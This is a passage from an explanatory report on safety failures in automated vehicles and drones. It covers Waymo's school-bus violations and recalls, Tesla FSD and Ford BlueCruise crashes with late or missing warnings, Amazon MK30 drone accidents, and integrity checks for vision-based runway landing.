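NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

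Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the cars had detected the buses and begun to yield. But the software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In some encounters it calculated that the waiting car might be in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

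In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. It deployed the release widely in mid-September, and in October its engineers traced a rise in school-bus incidents to the change.

The Austin school bus incidents fit the definition of a silent failure better than the Tempe death in one respect, because the cars had no operator on board who could have noticed the errors. Waymo does not mention any request for help from the cars in its filing. People had to find the errors afterwards from monitoring data, police citations and video.

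Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a software update that stopped its cars from prioritizing a clear road over waiting for the bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the Austin district complained that five violations came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The roll-out lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may not yet have had the correction, but that can't explain what happened in January, after the roll-out had ended.

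### A car that asked, and got the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

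In this kind of *remote assistance*, a person somewhere else gives a driverless car information or advice but doesn't steer or brake. The operator in Tempe was supposed to watch all the time and spot the danger without help, while the person assisting in Austin had the job of answering a specific question when the car sent one.

The car flagged the doubtful case in time for a person to act, as a classifier does when it declines to answer at low confidence, so this was not a silent failure by the car. The fallback failed when the agent confidently gave the wrong answer, "No", and nothing else in the system caught the error.

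The design question is how much one answer should count. If driving past a loading bus risks 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is as long as the chance of active signals is above about 0.1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90% sure the signals are on, and that agents wrongly answer "No" for one active bus in 50 but never make the opposite mistake. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

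0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1) ≈ 15%

This is still 150 times the threshold. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 0.4%, and the car should still wait. On these numbers, a remote agent's answer shouldn't be enough to send the car past a bus that its sensors strongly suggest is loading.

Outsiders can't replace the invented error rate with a real one. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff step in to help their cars, and all seven refused to say. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident or why the agent answered as they did.

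The wrong answer also explains only one case. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route, and the preliminary findings don't include what that car detected or whether it sent a request for help. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

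### A new inquiry into the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed.

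The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

The NTSB has not yet published its final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation.

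### The argument from total harm

Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers also speed, drink and look at their phones, so a defender of driverless cars can fairly argue that the cars should be judged by how many people get hurt in total rather than by their worst moments.

The latest figures strongly favour Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The totals in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

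| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

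In a September 2026 statement, Waymo concluded that at least 841 people had avoided injury, counting one person for each injury crash that didn't happen. If that is even roughly right, taking the cars off the road because of the school buses would probably lead to more injuries than it prevented.

The comparison has weaknesses, but none seems large enough to reverse it. Many minor crashes by human drivers never reach the police, so Waymo raised the human injury figures to compensate. It didn't do this for the airbag figures, which also show an 82% reduction. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over an alert, sober driver would be smaller. Waymo's figures also don't adjust for the time of day.

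The number of injuries avoided is less certain than the crash rates because it depends on how many miles of human driving the taxis replaced. Taxis drive empty between passengers, and some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

### What the average can't show about a school bus

The comparison counts only collisions, so it leaves out a car that drives past a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone. The 19 Austin violations therefore don't affect any figure in the table, and neither would a much larger number of them.

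Even failures that cause collisions can barely change the overall crash rate if they occur only in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual situation in which Waymo's cars injure people at 100 times the average human rate. Over 271 million miles, that would cause about ten extra injury crashes and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%.

The fleet would still have prevented more than 800 injury crashes, so someone who cares only about total harm could accept this. Waymo can also teach its cars to wait for school buses and keep nearly all of that benefit. The prevented crashes are therefore a reason to keep the cars running while engineers fix the fault, but they don't show that the fault has been fixed.

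The average also combines many versions of the software. The faulty behaviour lasted about nine weeks, from the wide release to the end of the roll-out. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total. A new release could introduce a different fault in every car at once, and years of good figures from earlier versions would give only limited reassurance.

Some situations fall outside the comparison altogether. It covers surface streets and excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. Yet several of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned unusual conditions on fast roads:

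- In May, it recalled 3,791 vehicles after one failed to stop for floodwater on a high-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.
- In June, it recalled 3,871 because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA (2026).
- On 30 November, all 4,488 of its vehicles came under recall, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

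Uber's record before the Tempe death shows how little a crash history can reveal about a rare case. In the 18 months before the death, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two, a bent post and a parked car, and an operator was steering when it hit the parked car. None of the incidents suggested that the cars might fail to handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

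A direct test of the school-bus problem would compare Waymo's violations per encounter with a stopped school bus to the same rate for human drivers. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no numbers.

Even a record with no collisions would take a long time to become convincing. If Waymo's cars had met 10,000 stopped buses without hitting a child, the true collision rate could still be as high as one in about 3,300 encounters. Violations are far more common than collisions, so they would reveal a problem much sooner.

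## Driver assistance that warns late or not at all: Tesla and Ford

Unlike Waymo's taxis, most cars that can steer themselves have a driver to fall back on. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and Ford's BlueCruise control the steering, speed and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers call this *partial automation*. Its safety depends on the driver noticing mistakes in time, and US agencies have investigated crashes involving each system in which the car warned the driver late or not at all.

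### Tesla's cameras and the software that checks them

Tesla's driver assistance once used radar as well as cameras. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, so sun glare doesn't affect it and fog affects it much less than it does a camera. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed a *degradation detection system*, software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. Tesla sent the software to new and existing cars as an update.

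The system is a runtime monitor for the cameras. Low sun may still blind them, but a timely alert would keep the failure from going undetected.

NHTSA, the car safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately", rather than poor camera performance in glare. By this definition, a car with only cameras could avoid the defect if its alerts were reliable and early, and having radar would not guarantee that a car avoided it.

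### Nine crashes

NHTSA has counted nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog or airborne dust, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that ordinary road conditions were impairing the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

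The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. An earlier alert doesn't always prevent a crash, so the update might have prevented three at most, and the other six would probably have happened anyway.

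The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. To find every crash in glare, someone has to label the recordings that show glare, just as someone had to label the chest drains in the X-rays. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the current phase of the investigation, and a driver who got no alert may have had no reason to suspect the cameras.

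On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an *engineering analysis*, EA26002, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. In the opening summary, NHTSA extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and added six more recent incidents that might be related. The agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An engineering analysis is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek reports that the agency typically finishes one within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

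### What NHTSA asked in July

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA makes 24 requests. In one, it asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before FSD hands over control. In another, it asks for the detector's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. NHTSA could use these figures to check whether the detector does badly in one kind of weather.

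NHTSA also asked Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver looking at a phone may hear a chime but is unlikely to notice a yellow message. Tesla may have wanted to make a frequent alert less annoying.

The request that drew the most press attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. But the letter gives only the document's title, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

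Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. An AI-written Chinese article, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), still described the investigation as under way on 5 December 2026, so the defect remains an allegation.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla addresses glare with "direct photon counting", which it called a breakthrough on an earnings call in April 2025. Cameras normally process their sensor readings into a picture, which can lose detail in very bright areas. Tesla's network uses the readings more directly, and the company says this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If so, it is better than any alert, because glare would no longer require the driver to take over. It would probably help less in fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. In November 2026, according to 试驾备忘录, Tesla also changed how FSD controls its speed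 in bad weather. Driving more slowly gives both the software and the driver more time to react.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends the removal of radar by arguing that sensors can contradict each other. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose, and Musk thinks this ambiguity adds more risk than the extra sensor removes. According to reports relayed in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), he also wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would outperform cameras alone, but that no good enough radar was available. These positions are compatible, since a poor radar might do more harm than good while a better one might help. But by the reasoning in the private message, the case against radar depends on the quality of the equipment, which has improved since 2021.

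Tesla also holds the driver responsible. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. A driver watching the road can see fog, but will find it harder to judge how badly the sun is affecting a camera elsewhere on the car.

In its July letter, NHTSA compared 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk with that footnote. Tesla had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting while FSD was driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The agency asked whether such statements imply more capability than the system has. It also wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

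### Braking for nothing

On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into the opposite error, after owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y had complained that their cars braked without cause. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. There had been about 300 reports when the case opened. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The braking also hadn't brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

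Software that brakes less readily for doubtful obstacles risks missing some real ones. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased the number of misses. No public evidence connects the reduction in false braking with any of the nine crashes. Ford, however, has publicly explained how it made this trade-off.

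### A stationary car at 70 mph

Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera and radar, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they keep their eyes on the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, published its findings in March 2026.

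According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. A radar echo from a bridge or a road sign can look like a stopped car, and Ford didn't want its cars to brake suddenly on a motorway for a sign. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but didn't mention this limit.

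Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still stop the car, but only if the camera and radar combined gave the highest confidence score, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that score when approaching a stationary car at night at highway speed. So Ford knew of a situation in which neither system was likely to brake, and most of its drivers did not know about it.

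The crash in Philadelphia, on 3 March 2024, left a record of what the sensors detected:

| Seconds before impact | Combined camera and radar record |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0 | Software requests a collision warning |

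The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved round the obstruction. An image from the Ford's front camera, taken one second before impact, shows the stationary car about 100 feet away and what appears to be a person beside it. The camera software reported no threat. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone, which may not have been enough to trigger the braking system.

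This gives Musk's argument some support, since the car had two kinds of sensor and their disagreement may have prevented it from braking. But braking from 15 metres at 72 mph would have made little difference. The larger problem was that neither sensor had identified the other car sooner.

In the San Antonio crash on 24 February 2024, the module that should have recorded this information saved no data about the crash, so nobody can tell whether the car's sensors detected the stationary Honda. Data from other modules show that the car never requested emergency braking.

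According to KVIA, Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the rest of the findings, since a design can be hazardous even when no part is faulty. ArcaMax reported in April 2026 that NHTSA, which can seek a recall, was still conducting its own investigation of BlueCruise.

### What the two drivers were doing

The driver in San Antonio was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and he had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road. He spent 4 of those seconds looking at the screen, and never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

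In Philadelphia, the Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14% and 0.19%, about twice the legal limit. A photo from the driver-monitoring camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

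The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver was very drunk, which may be why he had stopped there.

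In Philadelphia the agency blamed alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone, again resulting from overreliance. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of five, and the emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

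Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. It didn't learn about either crash from its cars. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes with partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. The NTSB suspects that much of the difference is because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically. The totals therefore don't show which system is safer, and some manufacturers probably never hear about many of their crashes.

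### A monitor for the driver

BlueCruise uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to check that the driver is watching the road. It gives an alert after the driver looks away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. In San Antonio, the monitor therefore classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. It gave the same result in Philadelphia with high confidence, which was badly miscalibrated if the driver was looking at a phone. When investigators tested a volunteer in another Mach-E with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the monitor recorded every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen.

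Better driver monitors exist. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so such a monitor should have alerted him.

It might not have been enough, because he had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen each time. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that drivers learn the sequence of alerts and fit other activities into the gaps. An alert can make drivers look up without making them pay attention to what is ahead.

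### Can a supervisor catch a silent failure?

In a simulator experiment summarised by the NTSB, William Horrey and Christopher Wickens tested how looking away from the road affects drivers' reactions. Occasionally, just after drivers looked back at the road, a hazard appeared that would hit them in about 2.5 seconds. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

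A car travelling at 70 mph with good brakes on a dry road needs about 117 metres to stop if the driver responds in 1.5 seconds, and about 133 metres if the driver takes 2 seconds. If a stationary car is 117 metres away, the quicker driver just stops in time and the slower one hits it at about 33 mph. To stop in time, either driver has to notice the danger roughly four seconds before the car would reach it, so an alert "immediately before the crash", as in the Tesla cases, is almost the same as no alert.

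The people in the experiment were driving the car themselves. Someone who has been supervising driver assistance for an hour may do worse, because they rarely have to respond to a hazard. In another laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people watched very short clips of road scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

Making such a system more reliable may not make it safer, because drivers may pay less attention when failures are rare. Suppose the system misses a hazard once every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of the misses, leaving one uncaught miss every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, so it misses a hazard once every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now catches only 90% of the misses, there is still one uncaught miss every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but the kind of complacency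 seen in Tempe could have this effect.

Drivers and cameras also tend to have trouble with the same things, such as glare, fog and an unexpected stationary car at night. They therefore back each other up less well than their separate failure rates suggest, as do two networks that share a weakness.

Crash investigations are a biased sample, however, because they leave out the mistakes by FSD and BlueCruise that drivers presumably correct every day. Comparing crash rates avoids this problem. In 2024 the IIHS compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no reduction in crashes. The cars were Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems such as FSD. By contrast, collision warnings combined with automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by half, according to an IIHS finding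 that Homendy cites.

Emergency braking backs up a person who is already driving, whereas partial automation relies on the person to step in when the system fails. The evidence suggests that people do this badly, at least when they rarely have to step in and get no warning when they do.

A US rule due to take effect for most new cars in September 2029 will rely less on the driver. Emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph braked as early as the rule requires at 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would drop from about 76% to less than 1%. The car would have to start braking 146 feet (about 45 metres) from the obstacle. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors first registered the stationary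 car at 15 metres.

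## Delivery drones and vision-based landing

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which weighs about 83 pounds (38 kg), takes off, flies and lands by itself, with no driver on board to notice a problem in time. It rises on six propellers, cruises on its wings at about 70 mph and drops its parcel from a height of about 13 feet. Its accidents since late 2024 include two motor shutdowns in mid-air, two collisions with the same crane and a cable strike in Michigan. No investigator has publicly blamed a neural network for any of them, but they show how errors get past automated checks and how one weakness can affect several aircraft.

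### Motors off at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt. Ignoring air resistance, an 83-pound drone falling from 217 feet would hit the ground at about 80 mph, with as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car moving at 13 mph.

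*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Claims Journal, reports that the drones' lidar, which points at the ground to measure height, gave false readings. The software then registered a landing and switched off the propellers, as it should after a real one.

Accounts conflict on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing documents from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The agency's statement of probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software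 update" and doesn't mention rain. The same record lists the weather as good enough for visual flying, which doesn't rule out light rain.

There is therefore good evidence that the update played a role, but whether rain did too is still disputed. If it was raining, the update may have worked in dry weather and failed in a condition that Amazon had not tested enough. If it wasn't, the fault appeared in ordinary weather, where a basic test was more likely to find it.

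*Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction", but neither Bloomberg's account nor the NTSB's statement of cause identifies a neural network. A program can detect a landing with a simple rule, such as "height below ten centimetres", and nobody outside Amazon has shown that the MK30's software did anything more complicated.

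The second crash is a clear example of a common-cause failure because both aircraft had the same update. The first crash was therefore a strong warning about the next flight, but it came only four minutes earlier.

### The missing contact switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two *squat switches*, metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30.

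At 217 feet, neither switch would have been touching anything, so the two switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading. The drone would have shut down only if at least one switch had also jammed. If each switch jammed independently on one flight in 10,000, about one false lidar reading in 5,000 would lead to a shutdown.

The vote can also be wrong, because two switches of the same design can jam for the same reason, such as ice or mud, and outvote a working lidar.

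Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that Amazon gave the New York Post a similar reply, saying it had incorporated "multiple sensor inputs" to stop false readings from causing future crashes.

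Amazon has a point that a drone doesn't need these particular switches. Air pressure also gives a rough height, and the load on the motors changes when the ground supports the drone's weight. Software can also compare each lidar reading with recent ones. A drone descending at 3 metres per second takes 22 seconds to come down from 66 metres, so a reading that drops to zero in one second must be wrong. That check would miss a reading that drifted down slowly.

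On the December crashes, though, the critics have the better argument. A working contact switch can't register a landing in mid-air, and any other checks the MK30 had at the time did not stop the shutdown. Kudrna declined to describe how the new altitude-sensing system works, so outsiders can't tell whether its inputs are independent or all come from sensors that dust or rain affects in the same way.

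Amazon had already paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025, saying that dust at its site near Phoenix could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the agency's accounts of the two strikes.

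| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | Mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | First drone departs |
| 9:49 | First drone hits the crane |
| About 9:58 | Second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | Next routine scan due |

The drones' planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet, so the drones would have cleared it by only about three feet on that route. The operator also estimated that they struck the crane between 150 and 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet, when it was roughly 150 feet west of the crane. Either the operator's estimate of the impact height was too low or the drone descended just before the impact.

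The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before contact ended. According to FLYING Magazine, it is unclear whether the descent came before the collision. If it did, the drone might have been reacting to something, while a descent after the collision would just be the fall.

Amazon's rooftop scans, like periodic tests of a safety valve, miss problems that arise between them. With scans at about seven and noon, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. The crane had been up for about two hours, so the scan before that may have been accurate.

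The MK30's onboard perception system should have been a second check, because Amazon designed the drone to make an emergency landing if it encounters an unexpected obstacle. The system may have missed the crane, detected it too late or not been checking for cranes at that stage of the flight. The NTSB's factual account of the first strike, as reproduced by NTSB Reports, gives no probable cause and doesn't establish which of these happened. A neural network could have been at fault, but nobody has shown this.

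Amazon told Reuters that it had looked into the collisions and was confident that neither its drones nor their supporting technology was to blame, according to Briefly's *The FAA Is Investigating Multiple Amazon Drone Crashes*. That may be true in the narrow sense that no part was broken, but the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

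The nine-minute gap supports the pilots. The first drone flew for less than two minutes before the collision. If the second was on the same outward route, it took off about seven minutes after the first crashed. A sudden loss of data from a drone is a sign of trouble, and an automatic rule could have kept other flights out of the area until someone found the cause. The rule would work without a neural network or any information about cranes. It would sometimes delay flights because of a radio fault, but these delays would matter little if the other drones were still on the ground.

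### Cables in Texas and Michigan

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed onto a garage in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, after delivering a bottle of shampoo. The FAA is investigating (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). Three days after the crash, the NTSB was still deciding whether to open a case (Daleo, 2026, *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage*), but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating. Neither agency has announced a cause.

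Even the kind of cable is uncertain. The electricity company DTE told CBS News that the drone had become tangled in an electric line (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*). The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, which draws on press reports, reports that it hit a fibre-optic cable and then became entangled in power lines, so both accounts could be right. Without the drone's sensor data, there is no basis for saying that a neural network overlooked the cable.

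In a similar accident in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It then made what Amazon calls a *safe contingent landing*, which FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* describes as a feature that brings the drone down immediately in unexpected situations. The propellers had some damage, and nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the incident itself, and the NTSB decided it was too minor to investigate.

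We can't calculate an error rate from two cable strikes without knowing how many times the drones climbed near cables. But the strikes do suggest that Amazon should test images containing cables separately. A cable one centimetre thick, seen from ten metres away by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is only one pixel wide. A detector could miss many cables even if it found nearly every tree and building.

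### Runway points that check each other

In *vision-based landing*, a camera on the aircraft photographs the runway, and a neural network marks particular points in the picture, such as the runway's four corners. Because the runway's size and location are known, the aircraft's position can be calculated from these points using geometry. The method could provide guidance where satellite signals are jammed or an airport has no radio landing equipment. But if the network misplaces a corner, the calculated position will be wrong and still look as precise as a correct one.

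*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*. A satellite receiver has to calculate four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, and signals from four satellites are enough to do so. A fifth signal should agree with the result, and if it doesn't, at least one signal is wrong. A sixth can help identify which one.

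The corners of a runway allow the same kind of check. Each corner gives two numbers, its horizontal and vertical position in the image, so four corners give eight. The aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns, which leaves two numbers to spare. Software finds the position and orientation that fit all the points best, works out where the corners should then appear, and adds up the mismatches:

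score = Σ ((marked position − expected position) / σ)²

Here σ is the typical size of the error in each number, and the network estimates σ along with the point itself. If the score is high, the points are inconsistent with each other, and the software rejects the result.

A simplified example uses only the runway's width. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The apparent width of either end, in pixels, is 2,000 × 45 divided by its distance in metres. When the aircraft is 3,000 metres from the near end, that end appears 30 pixels wide, and the far end, 6,000 metres away, appears 15 pixels wide.

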